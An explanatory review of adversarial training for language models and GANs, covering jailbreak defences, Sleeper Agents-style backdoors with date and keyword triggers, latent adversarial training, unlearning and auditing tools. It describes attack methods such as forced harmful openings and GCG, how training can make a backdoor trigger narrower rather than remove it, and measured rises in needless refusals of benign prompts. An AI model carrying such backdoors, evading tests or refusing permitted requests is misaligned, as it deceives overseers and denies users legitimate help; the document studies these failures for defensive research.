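Suppose the chance of a bad start, s, is 1% for a plainly harmful request. The model refuses 99% of the time even if its chance of recovering, r, is 0, so ordinary tests hardly reveal the problem. If an attack raises s to 50%, a model with r = 0 refuses half the time, while one with r = 0.9 refuses 95% of the time.

To train this recovery, Akhondzadeh and colleagues use two copies of the same model:

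1. Several search procedures generate new attacks against the current model.
2. One copy, the student, receives an attacked request and writes an answer.
3. If a judge finds the answer harmful, the other copy, the teacher, reads the original request followed by the student's answer. The teacher is frozen and only computes its own probabilities for each next token.
4. The student updates to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's at every position in the answer.

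The teacher refuses the original request. Even partway through a harmful answer, it still tends to give higher probability to words that lead back to a refusal. The student therefore learns what to do after its own mistakes. Adversarial imitation had the same advantage over behavioural cloning. For Llama, an additional instruction tells the teacher that the request is harmful.

Akhondzadeh and colleagues also prove a bound on how much the student's recovery can differ from the teacher's:

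|r_student − r_teacher| ≤ √(K/2)

K is the KL divergence between the two models' distributions over complete continuations. If the teacher recovers 95% of the time and K is 0.02, the student recovers at least 85% of the time. But K adds up over all the tokens in the continuation, so an average divergence of only 0.01 per token gives K = 2 over 200 tokens, and the bound then no longer limits the difference between the two recovery rates. The training loss also only approximates K, so the main support for the method is experimental.

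In one experiment, Akhondzadeh and colleagues forced Qwen2.5 14B to begin its reply with the first words of a harmful answer. They compared a model trained with their self-distillation method to one trained with DAT, an earlier defence that uses fixed refusals. With eight forced tokens, the DAT model no longer refused directly. It sometimes complied but more often produced broken text. The self-distilled model still refused directly in a substantial share of cases, but its advantage shrank as the forced opening grew longer.

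They then ran a set of attacks on 100 new harmful requests. At least one attack succeeded for all 100 requests against the original Qwen model, 44 against the DAT version and 14 against the self-distilled version. On Llama 3 8B, the figures were 100, 47 and 8. After two rounds of self-distillation on the DAT version of Qwen, attacks succeeded for only one request.

### Unseen attacks and needless refusals

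A common objection is that adversarial training protects only against attacks like those used in training. The self-distillation results do not answer this objection, because the test used new requests but the same families of attack. AdvGame and AdvGRPO provide better evidence because they were tested on attack collections that other researchers had compiled.

The table compares each model before and after training. The WildGuardTest and DAN columns give the percentage of attacks that succeeded. The last two columns give the percentage of benign requests the model answered when those requests resembled harmful ones. For example, a user might ask how to kill (stop) a Linux process.

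| Method and defender | WildGuardTest | DAN | Benign, WildJailbreak | Benign, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvGame, Qwen2.5 7B | 38.6 → 1.2 | 36.3 → 10.3 | 100 → 94.4 | 82.4 → 81.2 |
| AdvGame, Llama 3.1 8B | 29.7 → 2.1 | 49.3 → 42.0 | 98.8 → 69.9 | 84.4 → 88.0 |
| AdvGRPO, Qwen2.5 7B, larger attacker | 23.7 → 1.7 | 39.3 → 24.0 | 99.2 → 88.8 | 95.6 → 93.6 |

The two studies measured different values for the same untrained Qwen model, so only the changes within a row are meaningful. On WildGuardTest, training stopped nearly all the attacks. It protected much less consistently against DAN, a collection of jailbreaks people had shared. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that their attacker's narrow range of strategies may explain their result.

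Paulus and colleagues also tested the finished models against attackers that were not used in training. Two of these write readable prompts, like the training attacker, and their success rates against Qwen fell from 45.0% and 48.8% to 7.2% and 10.0%. A third produces unreadable text, which AdvGame deliberately leaves out of training. Its success rate fell from 61.6% to 25.3%, and Self-RedTeam did slightly better than AdvGame against it, at 23.4%. The objection is too strong as a general claim, because the defence did extend to new attackers, although it worked much better against readable prompts than unreadable ones. Even a 1% attack success rate would be far from the reliability that Redwood wanted.

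The other drawback is needless refusals. AdvGame's Llama model did not answer about 30% of the benign WildJailbreak prompts, even though half of its training objective concerned benign requests. Its score on XSTest, which also measures needless refusals, improved, so relying on a single test can be misleading. The result is also consistent with Redwood's suspicion that a defender partly learns what attacks look like, since benign requests can look like attacks.

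Self-distillation reduced the proportion of harmless XSTest prompts that Qwen answered from 84.0% to 31.2%, compared with 50.0% for DAT. On Llama, the proportion fell from 80.0% to 44.0%, about the same as for DAT. Qwen's refusal rate rose from 4% to 64% on harmless figurative language and from 0% to 92% on requests to explain definitions. XSTest consists of prompts chosen to look harmful, so these figures overstate how often the model would refuse ordinary requests. Qwen's MMLU score fell by less than one point, which shows that a knowledge test reveals little about this problem.

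Akhondzadeh and colleagues had already tried to prevent such refusals by training the student to match the teacher on harmless prompts too. After a single round, Llama answered 75.6% of the XSTest prompts with this added training and none without it. Further rounds made the model safer against attacks, but it still answered fewer harmless prompts than it had originally.

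## The view that the adversary should act on a model's internal states

All the attackers in the previous section have to write a prompt, but some failures have triggers that no attacker can write. Paul Christiano imagined a model that behaves well until it receives the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a public factoring challenge. Nobody has published these factors, and finding the factors of a number this large is infeasible. The model could recognise them with a single multiplication, but an attacker would have to find them first, and even a complete understanding of the model would not help with that.

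Such a model could pass any amount of adversarial training and still fail years later, when someone published the factors. A model might also wait for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is unsolved, so an attacker could not even show that a triggering input exists. A more practical trigger is the date. Because anyone can type "2030" into a prompt, the model could instead look for detailed news from 2030, which nobody can yet write convincingly.

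Some researchers therefore want the adversary to search the model's internal states instead of its inputs. If an activation indicates that the factors are present, the adversary can switch it on without knowing what the factors are.

### Backdoors that survived safety training

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) tested whether safety training would remove backdoors that the researchers had built into language models. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but wrote code with security flaws when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

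They then applied supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training. According to *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026), none of these removed the backdoors. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) write more cautiously in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* that adversarial training often failed to remove the backdoor and could even strengthen it.

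Hubinger and colleagues suggested that adversarial training may have hidden the behaviour by teaching the models to recognise their triggers more exactly. For example, suppose a trigger has five features and a model misbehaves whenever at least three are present. Of the 32 possible combinations, 16 cause bad behaviour. An attacker who doesn't know the trigger finds the 15 combinations with three or four features, and the model is trained to behave well on them, so only the full trigger still works. A random search now finds bad behaviour 3% of the time instead of 50%, but the backdoor is as reliable as before. This can happen without the model intending to conceal anything.

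*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* argues from the experiment that if safety training cannot remove deception that researchers know about, it should do no better against deception that arises by itself. This does not necessarily follow, because deception trained in on purpose may be more firmly established than deception that arose by accident. The experiment does show that a model can behave well after adversarial training and still have a working backdoor.

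### Describing an input instead of writing it

Evan Hubinger had proposed a way round infeasible triggers five years earlier, in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019). His proposal builds on Christiano's idea of "acceptable" behaviour, which has to meet two conditions:

- A model that always behaves acceptably, and earns a high reward on average, is good enough.
- Requiring the model to behave acceptably at all times does not make a hard task much harder.

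The model is allowed to make honest mistakes or to do nothing useful. This standard is lower than good performance, but the model has to meet it every time.

Testing on ordinary inputs gives only a weak guarantee of this. If a model has behaved acceptably on n inputs, and every failure rate was equally plausible beforehand, the probability of at least one failure in the next m inputs is

m / (m + n + 1)

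After a million acceptable outputs, the chance of a failure is about 1% in the next 10,000 outputs and 50% in the next million. These estimates hold only if the inputs in use come from the same distribution as those in the test, but a model with a trigger may behave well in the test because the trigger is absent from it.

Christiano's solution was to relax the adversary's task so that it only has to describe a dangerous situation, for example "the input contains the factors of RSA-2048". He called this description a pseudo-input. If the model misbehaves on some pseudo-input, the adversary should be able to find one easily. A good model should also be able to behave acceptably on all pseudo-inputs fairly easily. The second requirement rules out descriptions such as "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone", since no model could pass that test.

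Hubinger replaced this restriction with a probability. For a description α, the model's penalty is

P(α is true of an input in use) × P(the model behaves unacceptably, given α)

The adversary chooses α to make the product large. Suppose one input in a million will contain the factors, and the model misbehaves on 99% of those inputs. The penalty is then 0.99 in a million, or about one failure per million uses. Far-fetched descriptions produce only a small penalty because few inputs match them. If the estimates are accurate, the penalty never exceeds the model's true failure rate. One commenter pointed out that it equals that rate only if the chosen description covers every failure.

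The overseer, a human who can consult the model or an older version that the human already trusts, has to estimate both probabilities. The overseer cannot run the model on inputs containing the factors, so the second estimate has to come from understanding how the model works. Hubinger concludes that the scheme depends on tools that would show what the model has learned, which conditions its decisions depend on, what objective it optimizes for, and what it would do in situations that nobody can construct. He considers three approaches: inspecting the finished model, training it to be easy to inspect, and designing its architecture for that purpose.

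An overseer can refuse to give a low penalty to a model it does not understand, so opaque dangerous models are not the hardest part. But the overseer would treat an opaque harmless model the same way. Hubinger therefore thinks the critical condition is that some model both performs competitively and can be shown to be safe. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is similarly strict about sampling. One of its rules is never to assume that a model's average loss is low because its loss was low on 100 random inputs.

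### Doubts about the penalty

In the comments on Hubinger's post, one reader objected that training against a measure of acceptability could make a model merely appear acceptable. Any remaining bad behaviour would then be harder to detect than if nobody had trained against the measure. Hubinger agreed that this was one of the main concerns, but replied that the measure only has to work before the model becomes deceptive, when the danger is ordinary overfitting. He hoped to use the measure to enforce a property that is easy to verify and rules out deception, such as caring only about the immediate task. This plan depends on enforcing the property before the model becomes deceptive, and the proposal gives no way to tell when that happens.

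Another commenter thought the adversary had the harder job, because it must propose dangerous situations, while the model only has to recognise one when it occurs. If the model has planned its misbehaviour, it has already worked out the situation in which it would misbehave, and an adversary with good tools could read the plan. But a model might change its behaviour only after learning something new or thinking for longer, in which case the adversary would have no plan to read.

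The same commenter pointed out that the definition of the penalty is circular. Once the adversary proposes a trigger, training should reduce the misbehaviour it causes. If this also makes the trigger less likely to arise after release, the adversary becomes less likely to propose it, and the training pressure against the misbehaviour disappears. A possible fix is to ask what would happen if training stopped immediately and the current model were released. The commenter also doubted that people, even with powerful assistance, could judge what behaviour is acceptable in a future they would barely understand.

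### Changing the activations

In latent adversarial training (LAT), the adversary changes the model's activations, its internal or "latent" states, instead of describing an input. In an early forum proposal, a system called the Surgeon tampers with the activations of the model in training, called the Agent, while the Agent runs. The Agent is trained to behave well despite the tampering. To expose the RSA-2048 backdoor, the Surgeon only has to find the switch between good and bad behaviour.

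Without limits, the Surgeon would have too much power, since it could make any model output any word by changing the last layer. The proposal therefore bars the Surgeon from changing the last few layers, restricts it to perhaps 10% of the activations in a layer, and limits the size of each change. It also recommends a simple search procedure for the Surgeon, since a second capable model might itself be unsafe.

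Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, put a version of this into practice. Let f be the layers up to the point of attack and g the layers after it. For inputs x with correct outputs y, the objective is

min over θ of Σ max over δ of L( g(f(x) + δ), y ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where θ stands for the model's parameters, L is the loss, δ is the change to the activations and ε is the largest permitted length of δ. One training step works as follows:

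1. Run the input through f to get the activations.
2. Compute how the loss depends on each activation, and move δ a small way in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If δ is now longer than ε, shorten it. With ε = 2, for example, a change of (3, 4), whose length is 5, becomes (1.2, 1.6).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times. This is the inner optimisation.
5. Run g on the changed activations and update θ to lower the loss. This is the outer optimisation.

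Suppose a model misbehaves with probability σ(8s − 4), where s is a switch inside the network. The trigger changes s from 0 to 1, which raises the probability from 1.8% to 98.2%. An adversary that can change s by at most ε = 0.25 can raise the probability to 11.9% without the trigger. The gradient that corrects the model is then more than six times as strong as on an ordinary input.

Gradient reversal changes the earlier layers, whereas LAT mainly asks the later layers to behave well whatever the earlier ones pass on.

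### Untargeted and targeted attacks

Casper and colleagues' method uses an untargeted adversary, which raises the loss in any way it can. They compared LAT with attacks on the input and with random changes to the activations. In each test, they gave the model several backdoors and then trained it further on clean data.

On photographs, LAT gave the best combinations of ordinary accuracy and robustness, measured by the area under each method's curve of best trade-offs. LAT improved this area by 68% more than input attacks did, both for new kinds of attack and for backdoors whose trigger was a small patch on the image. The advantage was only 1.5% for backdoors whose trigger was a natural feature of the photograph, and about 1% for a classifier trained on the examples from Redwood's injury project. Under some settings, both LAT and the ordinary adversarial training it is meant to replace made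 a language model more susceptible to its backdoor.

Sheshadri and colleagues use targeted attacks. They give the adversary an example of a bad output, ỹ, and it looks for the change δ that minimises

L( g(f(x) + δ), ỹ )

The model then trains to produce the good output y despite this change. An untargeted adversary can succeed by making a language model write nonsense, just as the attacker could in the zero-sum game that Paulus and colleagues rejected. A targeted adversary has to bring out the harmful behaviour. In a comparison on jailbreaks, untargeted attacks did about as well as targeted ones in some tests and much worse in others. But targeting requires someone to know roughly what the bad behaviour looks like.

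They usually attack four layers spread evenly through the network, with a separate limit on the attack at each layer. They change activations only at the prompt positions, because the good and bad answers contain different words. To preserve general ability, they mix in ordinary training examples or add a KL penalty for diverging from the original model.

### Jailbreaks and the cost of an attack

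Automated searches for jailbreak prompts take a lot of computation because words are discrete. R2D2, an earlier defence, tries many replacements for the tokens at the end of a prompt and trains the model on the ones that work best. A continuous attack avoids this search. Before the first layer, a language model turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and an adversary can follow the gradient to shift these numbers directly. The result need not correspond to any real word. Xhonneux and colleagues (2024) based a defence on such embedding attacks, and Sheshadri and colleagues extended it with attacks on deeper layers.

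They measured training compute by the number of passes through the model, counting plain refusal training as one unit. R2D2 took 6,558 units, while training with embedding attacks took 9, with or without the deeper attacks. The saving therefore comes from making the attack continuous, which embedding attacks already do. The gap in GPU hours was smaller, but R2D2 still used about 36 times as many as the method that combines embedding and deeper attacks.

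On Llama 2 7B, the combined method was on average the most robust of the four compared. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded against Llama 3 8B.

| Attack | Before training | Refusal training | With embedding and latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PAIR (another model rewrites the request) | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Forced harmful opening | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
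| AutoPrompt (computer search over tokens) | 15.1 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| GCG (computer search over tokens) | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Many examples in the prompt, with GCG | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

These attacks all work through the model's input or the start of its answer, so the protection extended beyond the artificial states used in training. But the Llama 3 experiment did not include a version with only embedding attacks, so it cannot show how much the deeper attacks contributed. The judge model was also unreliable. Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that in some cases more than half of the attacks it counted as successful had failed.

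The measured side effects were mild. Llama 3's MMLU score fell from 63.8% to 61.3%, and the model still complied with 99.8% of benign requests written in the style of the harmful ones. Needless refusals were much more common after adversarial self-distillation, although the two studies used different prompts. However, a user who claimed to be studying twentieth-century history could still persuade the model to explain how to make a petrol bomb.

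### Removing a backdoor without its trigger

For backdoors, Sheshadri and colleagues used five language models from an earlier competition. Each gave harmful answers when the prompt contained a particular keyword and harmless ones otherwise. The researchers then trained the models on ordinary prompts without the keyword, each paired with a preferred harmless answer and a rejected harmful one, so they knew roughly what the bad behaviour was.

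The baseline was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on such pairs with the same kind of comparison loss as AdvGame. In the LAT version, the adversary first changes the activations to make the model prefer the harmful answer, and the model then trains to prefer the harmless one anyway. A reward model from the competition gave safer answers higher scores. The table covers four of the five backdoors.

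| Trigger | With trigger: before | DPO | DPO with LAT | Without trigger: DPO with LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.90 | −8.71 | 2.66 | 4.33 |
| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 3.92 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | 3.95 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | 4.01 |

DPO alone left every score below zero and strengthened the fifth backdoor. Adding LAT made a large difference in all cases, and lowered MMLU accuracy by less than one percentage point compared with DPO alone. This is direct evidence that attacks on activations can weaken a backdoor whose trigger the developer does not know.

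The last two columns suggest that the removal was incomplete, although Sheshadri and colleagues call it very successful. If nothing remained of a backdoor, its keyword should have little effect on the score. For three of the triggers in the table, the gap between the scores with and without the keyword shrank by nearly 90% after training. For ILoveAppleJuice it only halved, from 7.95 to 3.95. Part of the remaining gap could be a reaction to an odd word in the prompt, but establishing that would require a control with unrelated odd words.

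### Knowledge that comes back

LAT's supporters argue that ordinary fine-tuning suppresses a behaviour without removing the mechanisms that produce it. Unlearning is a good test of whether LAT removes them, because knowledge that was only suppressed should return after a little retraining.

Sheshadri and colleagues used latent adversarial training (LAT) to make Llama 2 7B forget the Harry Potter books. They trained the model on a version of the text with generic details, while an adversary changed its activations to bring the original text back. The researchers then tried several ways to recover the knowledge. When the prompt included summaries of the books, the model's familiarity score fell from 0.575 to 0.116 with the baseline and to 0.039 with LAT. When the questions were in Spanish, it fell from 0.683 to 0.038 with the baseline and to 0.012 with LAT. MMLU accuracy dropped slightly more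 with LAT, to 43.9% compared with 45.6% for the baseline.

Another experiment tried to remove potentially dangerous knowledge of biology and computer security from the model Zephyr 7B. Before unlearning, the model answered 62.5% of the biology questions correctly, where guessing would give 25%. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to give the unwanted text a low probability, reduced this to 37.4%. With LAT, it fell to 26.9%.

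Then they retrained each model for up to 20 steps on the same two examples of the unwanted text. The gradient-ascent model recovered completely, to 63.0%. The LAT model recovered to 55.4%, regaining 80% of what it had lost. Across both subjects and two unlearning methods, retraining restored 74.7% of the lost performance without LAT and 59.9% with it. LAT made the knowledge harder to recover, but most of it was evidently still in the model. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore say that their results support, but do not confirm, the hypothesis that LAT removes the mechanisms responsible for a behaviour. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) examines how LAT changes a model's internal encoding of refusal.

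### Whether the perturbations cover a real trigger

Sheshadri and colleagues also make the stronger claim that their results suggest LAT is "a solution to the 'Sleeper Agent' problem". They did not test the models from *Sleeper Agents*. Their backdoors responded to fixed keywords, and all their models had fewer than 10 billion parameters. They also had examples of the kind of harm to look for, which a developer facing an unknown backdoor might lack.

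There is a more general reason for caution. Let Δ be the difference that a trigger makes to the activations at the attacked layer. If Δ is no longer than ε, the adversary is allowed to make the same change, and

loss with the trigger ≤ largest loss within ε

A model that behaves well under every permitted change would then also behave well with the trigger. But a developer without the trigger cannot measure Δ, so cannot know whether ε is large enough. The gradient search may also miss the worst change. And a trigger usually adds words to the prompt, which creates activations at positions the original prompt does not have.

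If ε is too small, the model can pass the training and still keep its backdoor. In the switch example, the adversary could raise s only to 0.25, while the real trigger raises it to 1. The table compares two changes that training might produce.

| Probability of misbehaving | No trigger (s = 0) | Under attack (s = 0.25) | Real trigger (s = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, σ(8s − 4) | 1.8% | 11.9% | 98.2% |
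| Switch disconnected, σ(−4) | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Threshold raised, σ(16s − 12) | 0.0006% | 0.03% | 98.2% |

Raising the threshold gives a lower training loss than disconnecting the switch, but leaves the backdoor intact. This is the internal equivalent of a model learning to recognise its trigger more exactly. In a dispute about the original Agent and Surgeon proposal, a commenter asked whether LAT would push a model to scramble its internal workings. The reply was that a model could do this only if it knew its own activations and could manipulate them. But the example shows that gradient descent could find this kind of defence without the model knowing its own activations.

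A larger ε closes the gap, but more of the training then goes into internal states that will never occur. Casper and colleagues note that many internal states cannot result from any real input. They see this as the method's strength, because an adversary can bring out a failure for which nobody has an input. But if ε is large enough, the adversary always wins and the model learns nothing useful. Sheshadri and colleagues chose ε by trying several values, and they report that the method is sensitive to ε, the layers and the data.

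Later work has tried other ways of removing unknown backdoors. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) uses backdoors the defender knows about to remove ones the defender doesn't. It tested three triggers: a word, a sentence taken from Hubinger and colleagues, and a paragraph. After the method was applied, the triggers still worked 2.9% to 5.9% of the time on average, depending on the model. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) still presents its work as a path towards removing unknown triggers, which suggests that researchers did not consider the problem solved two years after the claim for LAT.

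More elaborate triggers may be harder for any method that works on internal states. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) studies how to detect backdoors, and includes a model that misbehaves only if a biography in the prompt implies that the user is a software engineer. Detectors that read activations had more trouble with this trigger than with a fixed keyword. They also did worse on a model whose training had penalised any visible difference between its activations with and without the trigger, although the backdoor still worked perfectly. These results do not show that LAT would fail on such models. If the activations with and without the trigger are close together, a small change might even be enough to activate the backdoor, so that training could remove it. The keyword experiments did not test this, because none of those models had been trained to hide its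 trigger from a method that acts on activations.

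## The view that adversaries serve better as tests than as teachers

Redwood used the same kind of attack to train its injury filter and to measure it, so it could not tell how much of the filter's improvement came from learning the contractors' style. Some researchers avoid this problem by using the adversary only to test the finished model.

Suppose 20 of 100 models have a hidden fault, and a test detects it in 90% of the faulty models without raising false alarms. The test catches 18 models. Of the 82 that pass, two (2.4%) are faulty. The developer then trains the 18 models until they pass too. If this removes the fault from nine of them and the other nine only learn to behave well during the test, all 100 models pass and 11 are faulty. Training has nearly halved the number of faulty models, but the test can no longer detect those that remain.

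One objection is that testing does not fix a faulty model. A developer who refuses to train on the results still has 18 faulty models and must discard them or fix them another way. If the fault is dangerous and training is the only fix, having 11 faulty models may be better than having 20.

A compromise is to train against one adversary and test with another. In the example, a second test that also finds 90% of faults, independently of the first, would catch about 10 of the remaining 11, leaving only 1.2% of the models that passed faulty. But if whatever gets a model past the first test also gets it past the second, the second test catches no more faults. Elazar and Goldberg took this approach with their attackers on frozen encoders, and experiments with image generators show how much the independence matters.

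### A new critic as a measure of distance

A GAN's own discriminator is a poor judge of the finished generator, because the generator has trained against it. Gulrajani, Raffel and Metz (2019), in *Towards GAN Benchmarks Which Require Generalization*, freeze the generator and train a new critic from scratch to separate its images from real ones. How well the critic succeeds is the measurement, known as a neural network divergence:

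D(p, q) = max over f in F of E[ Δ(f(x_p), f(x_q)) ]

Here x_p is a real image, x_q is a generated one, Δ is a score that rises as f separates them better, and F is the set of functions a given network can represent. If Δ is the difference f(x_p) − f(x_q) and the slope of f is limited, this is the Wasserstein distance from the first section, restricted to what the network can compute. Gulrajani and colleagues' critic is a small image-recognition network of this type.

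They wanted a measure on which a generator could not score well by copying its training images. The usual measures were the Inception Score and the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which summarise the features that a standard image classifier computes. The table compares a GAN trained on CIFAR-10 with a "generator" that returns the training images.

| Measure | Better if | GAN | Copied training set |
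|---|---|---|---|
| Inception Score | higher | 6.49 | 11.3 |
| FID, against test images | lower | 38.6 | 5.63 |
| New critic, against training images | lower | 12.8 | 0.0002 |
| New critic, against test images | lower | 12.9 | 14.7 |

Copying wins on every measure except the last, which compares the output with real images that the generator never saw.

The explanation is the number of generated images a measure needs. Suppose m images are enough to estimate the measure accurately, and a generator has memorised m² good images. A sample of m images contains about m²/2 pairs, and each pair has a 1/m² chance of being the same image twice, so the sample contains half a repeated pair on average and looks much like m new images. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so a measure that needs only about 224 images (the square root of 50,000) can hardly distinguish the copied set from the full range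 of real images.

The new critic trains on about 25 million generated images. If the generator copied the training set, each image would appear about 500 times, often enough for the critic to memorize it and mark it as generated. A GAN keeps producing new images, so the critic has to learn a general difference between generated and real images.

The limit of this protection depends on the size of the critic. In a test on small ImageNet photographs, Gulrajani and colleagues counted how many training images a copier would need to beat a well-trained GAN. It needed 32 when scored by the Inception Score and 1,024 when scored by FID. It needed more than a million when scored by the full critic, but 32,768 when the critic had a quarter as many channels in each layer.

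A large critic can also memorise the real test images, which makes the divergence too high. Gulrajani and colleagues trained 64 GANs and measured each one against 10,000 test images and again against 1.29 million. The two measurements differed but were strongly correlated, so 10,000 images were probably enough to rank those models. The critic's design and software can also affect the score, so scores are comparable only if everyone uses the same implementation.

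The measure is not fully independent of GAN training either. On CIFAR-10, the GAN scored 12.97, better than the 16.17 and 18.11 of two generators that had not trained against a critic. The GAN may have produced better images, or it may have benefited from training against a similar network. Gulrajani and colleagues knew of no case in which a generator had exploited a neural network divergence outright. They do cite a clear case of reward hacking with another measure, in which other researchers trained a generator directly on the Inception Score and got images that resembled noise but had extremely high scores.

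A high divergence shows that the critic found a difference between generated and real images, but that difference may not matter. A low divergence does not rule out differences that the critic's architecture cannot represent. For example, the discriminator that read only the first symbol did not detect the missing pairs. A low divergence also does not show that the generator covers the full variety of real images, because there may be around 10⁵⁰ distinct ones, far more than any sample could include.

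### Flaws that independent generators share

Pathak and Dufour (2023), in *Sequential training of GANs against GAN-classifiers reveals correlated "knowledge gaps"*, used new classifiers to find out what kind of flaws GAN training leaves behind. By a knowledge gap they mean a difference from real images that appears reliably across a generator's output. Their main experiment used StyleGAN2, a high-quality image generator, and photographs of faces. Each round had the following steps:

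1. Train a pool of generators from different random starting points, each with its own discriminator.
2. Freeze them, and train classifiers to separate real photographs from the images of 15 of these generators.
3. Test the classifiers on images from 10 other generators in the pool.
4. Start the next round with new generators, which must fool their own discriminators and also one frozen classifier from every earlier round.

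From the second round on, the generator's loss was

−log D(G(z)) − φ · Σ log C_j(G(z))

where C_j is the frozen classifier from round j, D and C_j estimate the probability that an image is real, and φ is the weight of the classifiers. A weight of 0.001 was enough for the generators to fool the classifiers early in training.

The table shows the percentage of generated images that the classifiers recognised as generated. In all cases they also recognised at least 95% of real photographs.

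| Classifiers trained on | Generators, round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 0 | 99.3 | 2.8 | 3.7 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Round 1 | 0.0 | 99.6 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Round 2 | 0.1 | 73.4 | 95.7 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| Round 3 | 0.4 | 86.8 | 18.4 | 93.1 | 1.8 |
| Round 4 | 0.7 | 71.3 | 51.0 | 6.8 | 85.8 |

Before any generator had trained against them, the classifiers recognised 99.3% of the images from generators not used in their training. Independently trained generators therefore make the same mistakes, which their discriminators fail to correct. When the next generators had to avoid these mistakes, they again shared mistakes, and new classifiers recognised 99.6% of their images.

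The classifiers that the generators had trained against became almost useless, falling from 99.3% to 2.8% in one round. FID stayed between 36.4 and 37.0 throughout, so it did not reveal that one set of flaws had replaced another. The newer classifiers recognised fewer than 1% of the images from the original generators, so a developer who kept only the latest classifier could miss an old flaw that came back. In a variant where the generators had to fool only the previous round's classifier, old flaws came back, and the classifier from two rounds earlier could detect them again.

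These experiments also show how the compromise of using separate adversaries for training and testing can fail. Pathak and Dufour trained generators to fool one classifier, then tested them against other classifiers from the same round, none of which had been used in the training. The table gives the percentage of generated images that these other classifiers still recognised, for three standard architectures.

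| Tested with | Trained to fool ResNet-50 | Trained to fool Inception-v3 | Trained to fool MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 5 | 74 | 50 |
| Inception-v3 | 51 | 16 | 53 |
| MobileNetV2 | 31 | 36 | 41 |

A second ResNet-50 classifier was almost as easy to fool as the one used in training, although it had learned from different generators. A classifier with another architecture still recognised between a third and three-quarters of the images in most cases. Keeping the test classifier out of training is therefore not enough if it resembles the one used in training. It is safer to test with a different architecture, and safer still to freeze the generator first and then train that classifier on its output.

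The experiment had only two settings, and the other one gave a different result. Small generators of handwritten digits could not learn to fool unseen classifiers without a visible loss of image quality. How far an evasion carries over to other tests evidently depends on the model and the task.

A new classifier that recognises the images proves that a gap exists. If it fails, the gap may have closed, the classifier may have too little capacity to find it, or each generator may have developed flaws of its own. With StyleGAN2, a classifier needed images from several generators before it could reliably recognise those of another. Pathak and Dufour suspect that the drop to 85.8% in the last round means the generators were starting to make different mistakes.

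### Generated images as test data

Images that a classifier can easily identify as generated may still be good enough to test another model. *On Predicting Generalization using GANs* (2021) tests whether such images can predict a classifier's test error, the share of new images that it gets wrong. Estimating this error normally requires labelled images kept out of training. The method instead trains a GAN on the classifier's training images, uses it to generate new images, and takes the classifier's error on those as the prediction. The predictions were good across several kinds of GAN. With GANs already trained on standard datasets, the method needed no tuning.

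This is surprising because partial mode collapse is common in GANs. One possible explanation is that estimating an error rate takes far less variety than training a classifier. If the true error is 10%, a random sample of 10,000 images estimates it with a standard error of 0.3 percentage points. A generator that could produce only variations on 10,000 images would still give a useful estimate if those images were representative of the data.

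If a classifier does well on its training images and badly on generated ones, it has probably learned the training set too closely. A low error on generated images is less informative about rare cases, because the GAN learned from the same training set. It cannot be expected to produce a kind of image that was missing there, and it may also have dropped kinds that were present. The error on generated images is also only an estimate of the error on new images from the same source as the training set. If developers trained classifiers on the generated images, they would lose this independent estimate, as with any other test.

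### Searching for harmful replies with a discriminator

In *Limitation Learning*, Kasmanoff and Zalkikar (2025) propose using a discriminator to find harmful replies that a dialogue model might give. They train a model by adversarial imitation, as Ho and Ermon did with simulated robots. The state is a line of dialogue and the action is the reply. After training, the discriminator can score any reply, including ones the model has never produced. If it gives a high reward to a nonsensical or toxic reply, the model might have learned to produce that reply under slightly different training.

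Their data came from a collection of film dialogue with more than 220,000 conversations. They used single exchanges and limited each line to five tokens, from a vocabulary of 1,929. The policy, a small recurrent network, first learned by behavioural cloning from about 8,000 exchanges and then trained adversarially on 12,000 lines, with five discriminator updates for each policy update. Its reward for a reply was −log D, where D is the discriminator's estimated probability that the reply came from the policy rather than from a film.

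The discriminator gave some of its highest rewards to replies that combined words with a question mark, such as "ok what ? she good ?", and some of its lowest to replies made up only of question marks. The question mark is one of the most common tokens in the data, and the real reply in these cases was often a question. Kasmanoff and Zalkikar then tested the discriminator on random sequences of five tokens. Most received low rewards, but a few received high ones despite being nonsense.

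These results show that the discriminator rates some random sequences highly, which is useful to know before using it as a reward. They are much weaker evidence about harmful replies. The published examples contain nonsense but no clearly harmful reply, and nobody measured how often the policy would produce the highly rated random sequences. The discriminator also learned to recognise film dialogue rather than harm, so a threat common in films could receive a high reward. A dangerous reply in an unfamiliar style could receive a low reward and escape notice. Kasmanoff and Zalkikar suggest applying the method to large language models but did not test this, so its value for finding harmful replies remains unproven.

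### Language models as auditors

Writing prompts and reading the answers is a more direct way to search for harmful replies. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues automated this work. One language model wrote questions, a chatbot answered them, and a classifier scored the answers for offensive language. The setup is the same as when attackers and defenders are trained together, except that the chatbot does not train on the results.

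Current tools audit whole conversations. *Anthropic's Petri (2025)*, a free tool from the company that develops the Claude models, works as follows:

1. A researcher describes a scenario in a few sentences. For example, the model under test might work for a hospital and discover that administrators plan to shut down systems that recommend expensive treatments.
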